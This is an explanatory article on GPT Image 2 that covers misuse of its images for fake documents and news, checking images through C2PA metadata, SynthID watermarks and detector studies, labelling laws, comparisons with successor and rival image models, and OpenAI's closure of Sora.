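Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence. A test can show that a model is able to make a deceptive picture, and an incident report can show that somebody used one. Neither gives the rate of misuse, which requires counts of both deceptive uses and all uses.

In October, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* that OpenAI's new generator had produced images supporting false claims about US election candidates in response to 80% of NewsGuard's test requests. This figure measures what the generator can produce, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of whether people can tell the images from real ones. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT readily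 made fake front pages of real newspapers. Going by the dates, both tests probably used GPT Image 2's successors.

Nobody has measured how often GPT Image 2 is misused, and doing so would be difficult. The same fake front page can be a birthday joke or a political smear, depending on who sends it to whom. The most successful frauds also never appear in the statistics, because nobody notices them. Canada's privacy commissioner declined to settle on an exact number even for the sexualised deepfakes that people made with xAI's Grok, for which news estimates reached about 1.8 million images.

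There are good reasons to think the alarm is exaggerated. People staged and retouched photographs long before image generators existed, and a false caption can make a genuine photo misleading at no cost. In May 2023, almost three years before GPT Image 2, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon coincided with a brief fall in the stock market. Wu and colleagues point out that even a visibly flawed picture can do harm if it seems to come from someone with authority or calls for an urgent response. Better realism may therefore add less harm than you would expect from looking at the pictures.

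*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) makes a similar argument about identity documents, concluding that the risk of forensic-quality fakes may be overestimated. Vinogradov tested Stable Diffusion, Flux, Nano Banana and other models in January and found that they could imitate the surface of a document but not its structural and forensic features. The tests came before GPT Image 2, but better lettering alone wouldn't reproduce those features. A generated identity card may still fool someone who only glances at an email attachment, even if it would fail a proper examination.

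This argument is strong for banks, courts and employers, which can ask for the original, but much weaker for a private person who sees a picture on social media and has nothing to compare it with. GPT Image 2 is also cheap enough that someone can make many versions and use only the best.

### Checks that don't depend on looking harder

Looking longer doesn't seem to help much. In Tan and colleagues' study, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. The slower answers were probably less accurate because people spend longer on the hardest pictures, but the extra time didn't make up for the difficulty.

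Someone who receives a notice that seems to come from a company can ask the company whether it is real, using a phone number or address from its official website or an earlier letter. The contact details on the notice may be the forger's. A logo, seal or reference number in the picture isn't enough to prove that the notice is real.

**Experts cited by ChannelNews recommend checking documents against the original transaction systems.** A receipt should match a payment, and a payment screenshot should match money in the account. For a bank statement, a quick first step is to check that the account number is the same throughout, since nine of the 14 valid concerns in Ren and colleagues' study came from mismatches within a single file. The other five came from comparing tax or account numbers across the applicant's documents. But matching numbers don't prove that the bank issued the statement,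 so an important decision needs confirmation from the bank.

**A second source can help confirm an image**, but it has to be independent of the first, and another picture may not be. GPT Image 2 can make eight matching images from one request, so several views of a fire could all come from one person's prompt. A correct street sign doesn't confirm that a scene is real either, because Thinking mode can look up real details and include them in an invented scene.

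Few people trace a picture to its source, even on r/RealOrAI, a forum devoted to spotting fakes. Elmas found this kind of evidence in only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons, but in 20.6% of the forum's summaries of its discussions, apparently because one good link can be enough to end a discussion.

| If the picture shows | Check |
|---|---|
| A receipt or payment | The transaction in the bank account or the seller's records |
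| A company announcement | The company's own website, or a call to a number found separately |
| A bank statement or payslip | A copy directly from the bank or employer, with the person's consent |
| A contract | The signed original |
| A medical scan | The record at the hospital that made it |
| An accident or disaster | The emergency services, or a reporter who is there |

Sometimes it is right to act before confirming whether an image is real. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. According to Kamali and colleagues, Network Rail stopped the trains until it could inspect the bridge, which delayed 32 services. Those delays were minor compared with the risk of sending a train over a broken bridge.

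## Checking where an image came from

To check whether an image came from GPT Image 2, it is best to read its C2PA metadata first, then test for an invisible watermark, and run a general AI-image detector only if both checks find nothing. OpenAI adds the metadata and the watermark to its images, so finding either is strong evidence of where the image came from. A detector's result is only an estimate based on the pixels, and it is often wrong for images of documents.

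All three checks work best on the earliest copy of the file. If a picture arrives as a screenshot or through a chat app, it is worth asking the sender for the original.

### C2PA metadata

C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is a signed record of a file's origin. OpenAI has attached it to images since 2024, starting with DALL-E 3, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). So GPT Image 2's images have had it since launch.

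After the model makes a picture, OpenAI's software writes a record called a manifest, with details such as the tool and the time. The manifest includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and OpenAI signs the manifest with a secret key. A checking program confirms the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the hash. If someone has changed the picture without updating the manifest, the two hashes won't match.

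OpenAI has a public web page where anyone can upload a file for this check, and an interface for developers, which OpenAI's *Content provenance* documents. The developer version reports one of four states:

| State | Meaning | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The record is intact and the signer is on a recognised list | Strong evidence of who issued it |
| Valid | The record is intact, but the signer isn't on the list | Weaker evidence of who issued it |
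| Invalid | The record fails a check | Ignore what it says about origin |
| Not present | The file has no record | Nothing |

The tool reports OpenAI's credentials as "detected" only if a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and lists an AI-generation step. The issuer's name matters because camera makers and news organisations also use C2PA. A news agency's photo can have valid credentials and have nothing to do with AI.

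The record may not show which version of the model made the picture. OpenAI's sample result lists the model as "gpt-image", with no version number, but includes a date and time. A picture that ChatGPT made between 21 April and 8 September 2026 probably came from GPT Image 2. The date is less helpful for pictures from the API, where developers could still choose GPT Image 1.5 that summer and can still choose GPT Image 2 now.

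Even a trusted record shows only how someone made the file. Wu and colleagues point out that it can't confirm that the event in the picture happened. For example, a camera can sign a photo of a staged car crash. An image signed by ChatGPT can still be accurate, such as a diagram of a real crash. OpenAI's record also doesn't include the user's name or prompt.

Missing metadata proves very little about where an image came from. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a website can remove the metadata, usually without anyone intending to hide anything.

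### From an unnamed watermark to SynthID

An invisible watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot that loses the metadata. But it holds less information than the metadata, so OpenAI's checker may find a watermark without being able to give a model or date.

At the launch of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI announced an "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific watermark" and internal tools for recognising its own images. It didn't name the watermark, and the public had no way to test for it. Four weeks later, on 19 May 2026, OpenAI said it was adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API. The same day, it released a preview of its public page for checking images.

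The May announcement lists products instead of models, but it almost certainly covers GPT Image 2, which generated ChatGPT's images at the time. A news report from that month, *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*, refers to "GPT 2 images", presumably meaning GPT Image 2. In November, OpenAI said that API models close to retirement were exempt and gave GPT Image 1 and 1.5 as examples. It didn't list GPT Image 2, but that model could become exempt too, because OpenAI will shut it down in February.

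OpenAI hasn't said whether the unnamed watermark on pictures from the model's first four weeks was an early version of SynthID or something else, or whether the public page can read it. A negative watermark test is therefore even weaker evidence than usual that a picture from late April or early May wasn't made with the model.

The choice of checking tool matters too:

| Tool | Watermarks it can read | Access |
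|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's checking page | SynthID from OpenAI | Public |
| OpenAI's Content Provenance API | SynthID from OpenAI | Developers, with strict limits |
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| Gemini, Google's chatbot | SynthID from Google | Public |

Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Before that, only selected testers could use it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* confirms that the detector covers OpenAI's images and says that Apple's will follow. For a picture of unknown origin, the detector is now the best place to test for a watermark. OpenAI's page is better for a suspected GPT Image 2 picture because it also reads the C2PA metadata. Gemini's answer is the easiest to misread. If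 you upload a GPT Image 2 picture and ask whether AI made it, Gemini will correctly find no Google watermark, but that doesn't mean the picture wasn't made by AI.

### What a watermark result proves

OpenAI has become more careful about what a positive result means. In June, it told users that if its page found either signal, "the image was generated by OpenAI tools", and that errors were rare. By November, it said only that one of its tools had likely processed the file, and added that the signal didn't show how much of the picture was AI-generated.

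The newer wording is better, because people also use the model to edit real photos. If a café owner adds a green apron to a photo of a real waitress in a real café, the edited photo should give the same positive result as a picture of a café that doesn't exist. Google's detector can highlight which parts of a picture have the watermark. That could help with a small edit, but probably not if GPT Image 2 redraws the whole picture each time.

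False positives seem very rare. Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. But OpenAI hasn't published an error rate for images, even though it has published detection rates for its text watermark in 24 languages. So a positive result is strong evidence, but nobody outside the two companies can quantify how strong.

A negative result is weak evidence. Heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark unreadable, and many image generators don't add one. Some people claim to have found ways to remove SynthID, but Google disputes this. Wu and colleagues note that a picture without a readable watermark could equally be a real photo, a picture from a generator that doesn't use watermarks, or a damaged copy.

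The tool can also find one signal without the other. In OpenAI's sample result, it finds the metadata but no watermark. One reliable positive is enough, even if the other signal is missing.

OpenAI's limits will be a problem for companies that want to screen every receipt or invoice. OpenAI offers higher limits to newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but not for commercial fraud prevention. These companies are the most likely to turn to a general detector.

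### TextRich: five detectors and 12,095 images

General detectors look for traces that image generators leave by accident. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on text-heavy images from GPT Image 2. They took 5,986 real images from public datasets and generated 6,109 fakes, with about 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images in each of six categories: commercial posters, infographics, academic posters, receipts, tables and app screenshots. They based the prompts on general features of the real images, such as layout and style, without copying individual documents.

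They used each detector as released, with no extra training on GPT Image 2's pictures. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Detector | What it looks at | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | How neighbouring pixels relate to each other | 81.2% | 3.2% |
| FreqNet | Patterns of fine and coarse detail | 16.7% | 0.8% |
| SPAI | Differences from the detail patterns of real images | 14.1% | 4.0% |
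| CNNSpot | Traces it learned from an older kind of generator | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| UnivFD | General features from a large vision model | 7.9% | 6.4% |

UnivFD is close to useless here because it flags real images almost as often as fakes. NPR performs far better than the others. It detects the regular relationships between neighbouring pixels that a generator leaves when it expands its compressed version of a picture.

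NPR's 81.2% is an average of very different results, however. It missed 1,147 fakes, including almost all of the 1,000 fake tables, so it must have missed only about 150 in the other five categories and caught roughly 97% of the fakes there. CNNSpot had nearly the opposite pattern. It caught more than 62% of the fake tables, so at least 620 of the 743 fakes it found were tables. On academic posters, every detector except NPR caught close to nothing.

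When Wang and colleagues saved the images as JPEGs at quality 65, a moderate setting, the share of fakes that NPR caught fell to nearly zero in all six categories. A detector that accepted every image as real would have been about as accurate, at 49%. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels did less damage, and blurring them made almost no difference.

This raises a doubt about the original 81.2%. All the fakes were PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly, while some of the real images were JPEGs, so NPR may have been partly detecting JPEG compression. The blur result is also puzzling, because blurring should disturb the relationships between neighbouring pixels that NPR is supposed to use. A fairer test would save the real and fake images in the same format from the start.

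### Asking a general AI model

Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that can read pictures and text, whether each image was real. This is roughly what people do when they paste a picture into a chatbot and ask if it is fake.

| Category | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 84.7% | 3.7% |
| Commercial posters | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Infographics | 63.4% | 8.7% |
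| App screenshots | 61.4% | 0.5% |
| Academic posters | 59.5% | 5.5% |
| Tables | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| All | 59.2% | 10.4% |

Qwen did surprisingly well on receipts for a model that wasn't trained to detect fakes. But it called a third of the real commercial posters fake, and it flagged more real tables than fake ones. A chatbot's answer is therefore some evidence about a receipt or a screenshot, but not about a table. Other chatbots could have quite different strengths. Wang and colleagues didn't test Qwen on compressed images.

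### DeFakerOne and AIGDoc

*Venus-DeFakerOne*, from a team at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reports a much better result. The team's own detector was right on 68 of the 71 pictures in the team's own GPT Image 2 set, or 95.77%. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Only about a fifth of the pictures, roughly 14, are documents.

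The bigger problem is that the team describes only generated images in this set. If it has no real ones, a program that called every picture fake would score 100%. The result suggests that DeFakerOne can recognise images from GPT Image 2, which is plausible given DeFakerOne's 12.5 million training samples, but it doesn't show how often the detector mistakes a real photo for a fake.

*Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on its own dataset, AIGDoc. The GPT Image 2 part of the dataset has 1,000 real documents and 1,000 fakes, so guessing would score 50%. Eight detectors scored between 47.0% and 51.3% on this part, and the best, Effort, scored 74.2%. Some of the same detectors were excellent with other generators. PROBE, for example, scored 99.5% on documents from Seedream 4.5 but 51.2% on those from GPT Image 2.

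Fu and colleagues found two reasons why documents are difficult. Many detectors examine only the middle of a picture, which in a document may be blank paper, while the clearest traces are usually around the letters. They built their own detector to test this:

| Version of their detector | Accuracy on GPT Image 2 documents |
|---|---|
| Looks at the centre, trained on ordinary photos | 49.4% |
| Looks at the area with the most text, trained on ordinary photos | 59.7% |
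| Looks at the area with the most text, trained on documents | 83.9% |

The training included no GPT Image 2 pictures, so the gain should carry over to some other generators. It doesn't carry over to all of them, since the best version scored only 60.5% on documents from Nano Banana 2.

The other difficulty is choosing a cut-off, the detector score between 0 and 1 above which a picture counts as fake. Fu and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which a detector would wrongly flag 5% of real documents. For a detector called B-Free, it was 0.779 in areas without text but 0.214 in areas full of text. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, B-Free would miss many fakes that it could tell apart from real documents.

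Wang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, so *TextRich* may underrate detectors such as FreqNet and CNNSpot, which hardly ever flagged a real image. With a lower cut-off, they might catch more fakes but also raise more false alarms. I expect less improvement from UnivFD, which already raises many false alarms.

Small edits to electronic documents, as opposed to photographed ones, were the hardest fakes to detect. When Nano Banana 2 changed a few words in electronic documents, Fu and colleagues' best detector scored 50.0%. They didn't test edits by GPT Image 2.

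Businesses can also pay for detection. Google's Content Detection API looks for telltale noise and pixel patterns from Google's models and other popular ones, and Google recommends it for uses such as preventing insurance fraud (InfoQ, 2026). The same kinds of clues failed on compressed documents in *TextRich*. Before relying on any detector, a company should test it on a few hundred of its own genuine documents, in the format they normally arrive in, and use the results to set the cut-off.

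### If a detector flags a receipt

Suppose a company receives 10,000 expense receipts and 1% of them, or 100, are fake. It runs NPR, which performs as well as it did on the uncompressed images in *TextRich*. NPR catches 81 of the fakes. It also flags 3.2% of the 9,900 genuine receipts, which is 313. Of the 394 flagged receipts, only about one in five is fake:

(0.812 × 0.01) / (0.812 × 0.01 + 0.0316 × 0.99) = 0.21

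In the study, 96% of the images the NPR detector flagged were fake. That share would be lower for receipts, because very few receipts are fake, while half the images in the study were.

| Share of receipts that are fake | Share of flagged receipts that are fake |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 96% |

These rates come from all six categories together, so NPR's rates for receipts alone could differ. With Qwen's rates for receipts, the share of flagged receipts that would be fake is nearly the same, 19%. Both do much better than the people in Tan and colleagues' study, for whom about one flagged receipt in 73 would be fake.

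The 9,606 receipts that NPR doesn't flag would include 19 fakes, or 0.2%. That is a useful drop from 1%, but it depends on the files being uncompressed. Phone photos are often JPEGs, and if the company's receipts have been through compression like that in the study, NPR will catch almost no fakes and an unflagged receipt will be about as likely to be fake as it was before the test.

A watermark test should produce far fewer false alarms. If it found 80 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flagged one genuine receipt in 10,000 (both numbers are invented), about 80 of the 81 flagged receipts would have come from an AI tool. A flag still wouldn't prove fraud, because an employee may have asked ChatGPT to straighten a crumpled but genuine receipt. Whichever test flags a receipt, the next step is to look for the payment before accusing the employee.

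### Labelling laws

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require covered companies to use both visible and hidden labels, and apply to services that distribute AI-generated content as well as those that make it, according to Wu and colleagues.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. It requires AI providers to mark generated images in a form that software can read. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for obviously artistic or satirical work. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content.

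OpenAI warns its customers that C2PA metadata and watermarks don't replace any visible label the law may require. A company that publishes a realistic GPT Image 2 picture of a real person in the EU can't assume OpenAI's hidden marks are enough. A label doesn't make a false claim legal either, as shown by the detention of a person in China over the fake bridge collapse.

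## Choosing between GPT Image 2, its successors and rival models

GPT Image 2 is a poor choice for a new project in December 2026, because OpenAI will stop accepting API requests for it on 10 February 2027, less than ten weeks away. ChatGPT users have little to decide, since OpenAI has added both successors to ChatGPT. Developers whose software still calls GPT Image 2 need to choose a replacement early enough to test it.

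### The end date

OpenAI promises at least three months' notice before shutting down an image model, half of what it promises for its generally available models, and it gave GPT Image 2 exactly three months. On 26 November, endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent list, still showed the February shutdown date. Developers can also have their software check the optional `shutdown_date` field in the API's list of models. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through its sales team.

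OpenAI is also retiring its image models sooner. GPT Image 1 was in the API for about 18 months and GPT Image 1.5 for less than a year, and GPT Image 2 will have been there for 295 days. If Images 2.6 lasts as long as GPT Image 2, it will be gone by late August 2027, so test prompts written for this move will probably be useful again.

The deadline is hardest on products built around one model's style. In the forum post *Gpt-image-1 deprecation may break the visual identity of my game project*, a developer feared having to redraw every monster card because new cards from another model wouldn't match the old ones. Even a better model wouldn't solve that problem. Anyone in the same position with GPT Image 2 should make the remaining pictures before February and save good examples as style references.

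### What Images 2.5 added

Images 2.5 came out in September as two API models. Flare is the smaller, faster one, and Sunburst takes longer but follows edits more precisely. Both have two quality levels above "high" ("xhigh" and "max") and support transparent backgrounds, which GPT Image 2 has only in preview.

When OpenAI announced Flare, it promised "higher-quality images than GPT‑Image‑2 at 50% lower latency", but in its prompting guide it calls the quality "comparable". The independent evidence fits the guide's wording better, since Flare did about as well as GPT Image 2 on the reasoning edits in RISEBench++. OpenAI makes no similar claim about Sunburst's speed.

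Like GPT Image 2, both models can add text that the user didn't request. The software developer Simon Willison gave Sunburst a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. Sunburst also added a mug with OpenAI's logo and three books with titles on their spines. This is only one picture, and the books suit the scene, but such additions could matter to a company editing its own charts.

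### What Images 2.6 added

Images 2.6 followed in November, again as Flare and Sunburst. It has four new API features that GPT Image 2 lacks.

**Complexity** controls how much the model plans before it draws. It can be set to low, medium or high (the default), and OpenAI charges no separate fee for it. More planning can help with dense text and complicated layouts, but it can also slow the model down and introduce unwanted changes, so OpenAI suggests starting with low for a small edit. Quality is a separate setting for fine detail such as texture and small lettering. A higher complexity may help if the labels on a diagram are in the wrong places, while a higher quality may help if they are in the right places but hard to read.

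OpenAI's demonstration is a paper-cut scene of a football team celebrating. A large "CHAMPIONS" banner stands in front of the players at low and medium complexity, but is in the stands at high complexity. This is a sensible improvement, but OpenAI shows only one picture per level, so the difference could be chance.

**Markup** lets the user draw on the picture to show what should change. In OpenAI's example, someone circles a striped vase on a transparent layer the same size as the photo and asks for the vase to be cobalt blue. Both models recoloured the vase and removed the circle. Markup makes it easier to show what to change, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest of the photo will stay the same, and OpenAI still tells users to compare the result with the original. OpenAI says markup also works with supported 2.5 models.

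**SVG output** describes a picture as shapes instead of pixels, so a designer can enlarge a logo without blurring it or change one colour by hand. The API first generates an ordinary picture, then another model writes the SVG from it, and the developer pays for both steps. The API makes only one SVG per request and can't edit an existing one.

**GIF output** is a short animation of 2 to 16 frames. The default is nine frames of 0.2 seconds each, or 1.8 seconds in total. For a smooth loop, the prompt should specify that the subject returns to its starting pose.

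OpenAI also says that Images 2.6 is "50% faster than before" and that Flare can draw a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. "50% faster" could mean half the time or one and a half times the speed. If a picture took GPT Image 2 a minute and Images 2.5 30 seconds, Images 2.6 would take 15 seconds on the first reading and 20 on the second. Either would be a big change for an app whose users wait for each picture.

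| | GPT Image 2 | Images 2.5 | Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent background | In preview | Yes | Yes |
| Highest quality setting | high | max | max |
| Complexity setting | No | No | Yes |
| Edits guided by markup | No | Yes, since November | Yes |
| SVG and GIF | No | No | Yes |
| Announced end date | 10 February 2027 | None | None |

### Same rates, different bills

The successors cost the same per token as GPT Image 2, at $30 per million output image tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists half-price rates for both 2.6 models, presumably for batch jobs.

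The price of a picture can still differ between models, because they use different numbers of tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* says that the calculator for GPT Image 2 doesn't work for 2.5. *GPT Image 2.5 API*, from the reseller Segmind, reports that 2.5 used a quarter as many tokens as GPT Image 2 in 14 test calls. If that held for a high-quality square image, the cost would fall from 21 cents to about 5.

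Part of this saving may come from relabelling. GPT Image 2 uses 7,024 tokens for a square image at high quality and exactly a quarter of that, 1,756, at medium. Now that there are "xhigh" and "max" settings above it, "high" may no longer mean what it did. OpenAI warns that the same label doesn't imply the same quality across models, so it makes sense for developers to compare pictures at the same price as well as at the same setting.

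Sunburst 2.6 and Flare 2.6 share one entry in OpenAI's calculator, so they probably cost the same at the same settings. If so, the choice between them depends on speed and precision.

### The main rivals

Google's image models are the most obvious alternative. In *Google's new image model Nano Banana 2.1 generates better images* (2026), gen-ai.news reports that the model came out in October and costs less than its predecessor, but that Google's Pro model has tended to do better in real use. Gangwar reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) that Google moved its image-editing app to the new model in November. Google claims the change brings cleaner lettering and more precise edits, which would help anyone leaving GPT Image 2.

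Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite is a faster and cheaper model for making large numbers of simple pictures, as Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite for Faster AI Images*. Developers may know it as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, the name given in Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite*.

The table compares GPT-Image-2.6 with five rivals, including FLUX.2 [dev] from the German company Black Forest Labs. The rivals' figures date from around each model's release, so they are useful for drawing up a shortlist but too old for setting a budget. Nano Banana 2.1, Seedream 5.0 Pro and Qwen-Image-2.1 are newer than the versions listed, and their prices and limits may differ.

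| Model | Price per image | Largest picture | Reference images | Run it yourself? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.6 | Varies, at $30 per million output tokens | 8.3 megapixels | Four inputs in OpenAI's own example | No | November 2026 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 13.4 cents up to 2K, 24 cents at 4K | 4K | Up to 14 | No | November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6.7 cents at 1K, 15.1 cents at 4K | 4K | Up to 14 | No | February 2026 |
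| Seedream 4.5 | 4 cents | 4K | 10 or more, depending on the host | No | December 2025 |
| Qwen-Image | No fee on your own hardware | About 1.8 megapixels | Up to 3, in the editing version | Yes, under Apache 2.0 | August–September 2025 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | No fee for non-commercial use | 4 megapixels | Up to 10 | Yes, but businesses need a paid licence | November 2025 |

Seedream is easy to budget for because its price is flat. It also beat GPT Image 2 on the short texts in *WeGenBench*, mostly because GPT Image 2 added words. On the longer texts in *UltraText Bench*, GPT Image 2 did slightly better than Nano Banana 2. Neither result covers the newest versions, so a company that prints labels should test the models on its own labels.

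Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] are the only models in the table that a company can download. Confidential pictures can then stay on the company's own computers, and the developer with the monster cards can keep using a model without worrying that someone else will switch it off. Qwen-Image's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, but FLUX.2 [dev]'s standard licence doesn't let a business run the model for profit. A newer version of a model can also have a different licence.

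Hardware is the other obstacle. Qwen-Image has about 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 40 GB, more than most home graphics cards can hold. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 GB. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each reduces these totals to 10 GB and 16 GB but lowers quality somewhat. The part of the system that reads the prompt also needs memory.

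### When the cheaper model costs more

OpenAI recommends tracking the cost per accepted image. Suppose a company needs 1,000 product labels and is choosing between a model at 4 cents an image and one at 13.4 cents. An employee paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each label. The acceptance rates in this example are invented.

| | Cheaper model | Dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $0.04 | $0.134 |
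| Share accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Attempts needed | 2,000 | 1,111 |
| Image fees | $80 | $149 |
| Checking | $333 | $185 |
| Total | $413 | $334 |
| Cost per accepted label | $0.41 | $0.33 |

The model that costs less than a third as much per attempt ends up 24% more expensive overall. Its total image fees are lower, but its images take more than seven extra hours to check.

At these acceptance rates, the cheaper model is the better choice if a check takes less than about 14 seconds, as it might for a decorative background. With 30-second checks, it is the better choice if the company can accept more than 62% of the model's labels.

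### Moving an existing workflow

OpenAI's advice on where to start is simple. If GPT Image 2 is already good enough, test 2.6 Flare first. If GPT Image 2 falls short on a complex task, test 2.6 Sunburst, and then see whether Flare can do the same job faster. The procedure in its guide also works for a move to another company's model:

1. **Save a baseline.** Collect typical prompts, reference images and GPT Image 2's results, including difficult edits and exact text. Record the settings too.
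2. **Rerun the same prompts.** Keep the reference images, size, quality and file format the same, and leave complexity at its default.
3. **Inspect the results.** Check the text, the layout, people's faces and anything an edit should have left alone. For a series of edits, check every step as well as the last picture.
4. **Change one setting at a time.** Adjust either quality or complexity, repeat each request, and count how often the result is acceptable and how long it takes.
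5. **Move a small share of the traffic.** Track response times, failures, retries and the cost per accepted image before moving the rest.

The baseline is the urgent step, because the standard API can't be used to generate more examples after 10 February. It should include several pictures per prompt. Fifty prompts with four square pictures each would cost about $11 at medium quality.

A few requests will need code changes. OpenAI tells developers to leave out `input_fidelity` when editing with 2.6, and the 2.6 models don't support `reasoning.summary`. A request can include markup or a mask, but not both.

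In its guide to 2.5, OpenAI also advises keeping the old model available in case the new one disappoints, but developers can do this with GPT Image 2 only until the shutdown. A developer who starts moving traffic in early January will have about five weeks to switch back, while one who starts in February will have a few days at most.

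## How the release fits OpenAI's competition with Google and Anthropic

On 24 March 2026, four weeks before ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, its video generator. The company wanted to spend its limited computing power on products for work, where Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was winning customers. Images 2.0 fits that plan, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said that closing Sora helped produce it.

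### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The Sora app let people make and share short AI videos and put themselves in them. It came out in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

OpenAI said little about why it was shutting down Sora. Fortune (2026) counted four sentences in the announcement. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson said the decision came "as we focus and compute demand grows". Sora's researchers would keep working on simulations of the physical world to help develop robots.

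The Information reported that OpenAI employees had complained about Sora being a drag on computing resources. In another passage, quoted in Parekh's *AI*, the outlet reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that closing Sora would free up computing power to run "Spud", the company's next major language model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model*, wrote that OpenAI was moving resources and "top talent" to productivity tools.

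OpenAI had also had to restrict Sora videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after families and an actors' union protested (AP, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argues that closing Sora removed a legal risk before a possible stock market listing. That is plausible, but OpenAI didn't give it as a reason. The closure also ended a deal in which Disney would have licensed its characters and invested $1 billion.

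The Sora app and website closed on 26 April and the API on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. App users had less than five weeks' notice. Developers had six months, twice as long as OpenAI has given those using GPT Image 2.

The plan for Sora's researchers may have changed since. In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams because it had changed its mind about how best to build general-purpose robots. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that the exit from video may not be permanent.

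### Did closing Sora help to make Images 2.0?

Commentators have suggested that Images 2.0 benefited from OpenAI's shift away from Sora. The day after the launch, Marketing Edge (2026) wrote that OpenAI had redirected Sora's chips to business products and called Images 2.0 "the first public dividend of that pivot," but it gave no source for the connection.

The dates mostly count against the idea that closing Sora freed the computing power for Images 2.0. The Sora app was still running when Images 2.0 came out, so the computers that served its users weren't all free yet. If the reports about Arena code names are right, people were already testing versions of GPT Image 2 in December, three months before OpenAI announced the closure. OpenAI could have moved some research computing earlier without announcing it, and the closure may have made it easier to serve billions of images afterwards,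 but there is no public evidence of either.

Staff lists can't settle the question, because the two projects shared leaders before the closure. OpenAI's December 2025 image announcement lists Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, among the project's leaders. So a Sora researcher's name on a later image model wouldn't prove that they moved there because of the closure. Peebles announced his departure from OpenAI on 17 April, four days before Images 2.0, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports.

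The closest thing to an official explanation is an interview that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave between the closure announcement and the launch. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked why the company was concentrating on its GPT models when Sora had been making progress. Brockman said Sora was on "a different branch of the tech tree" and that developing both branches was very hard with limited computing power. He said OpenAI could keep investing in image generation, which was very popular in ChatGPT, because it was "based on the GPT architecture". An improvement to the shared technology can help with text, speech and pictures at once.

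So the same policy explains why OpenAI dropped video and kept images, but Brockman didn't say that OpenAI moved anything from video to images. On launch day, Brockman (2026) marvelled at what people could now create "with a little bit of compute", again without mentioning Sora.

The interview is also the best public clue to how GPT Image 2 works, which OpenAI declined to explain at the launch. Brockman said that ChatGPT's image generation was not on the "diffusion model tech branch", which makes an autoregressive design more likely. His remark isn't conclusive, because GPT Image 2 wasn't out yet and he may have been describing its predecessor.

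### Taking turns with Google

OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator went viral in March 2025, when people used it to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It brought millions of new users to ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. By September, Google had its own popular image generator, Nano Banana, and the two companies have been overtaking each other since.

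| Date | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | |
| By September 2025 | | Nano Banana |
| November 2025 | | Nano Banana Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | |
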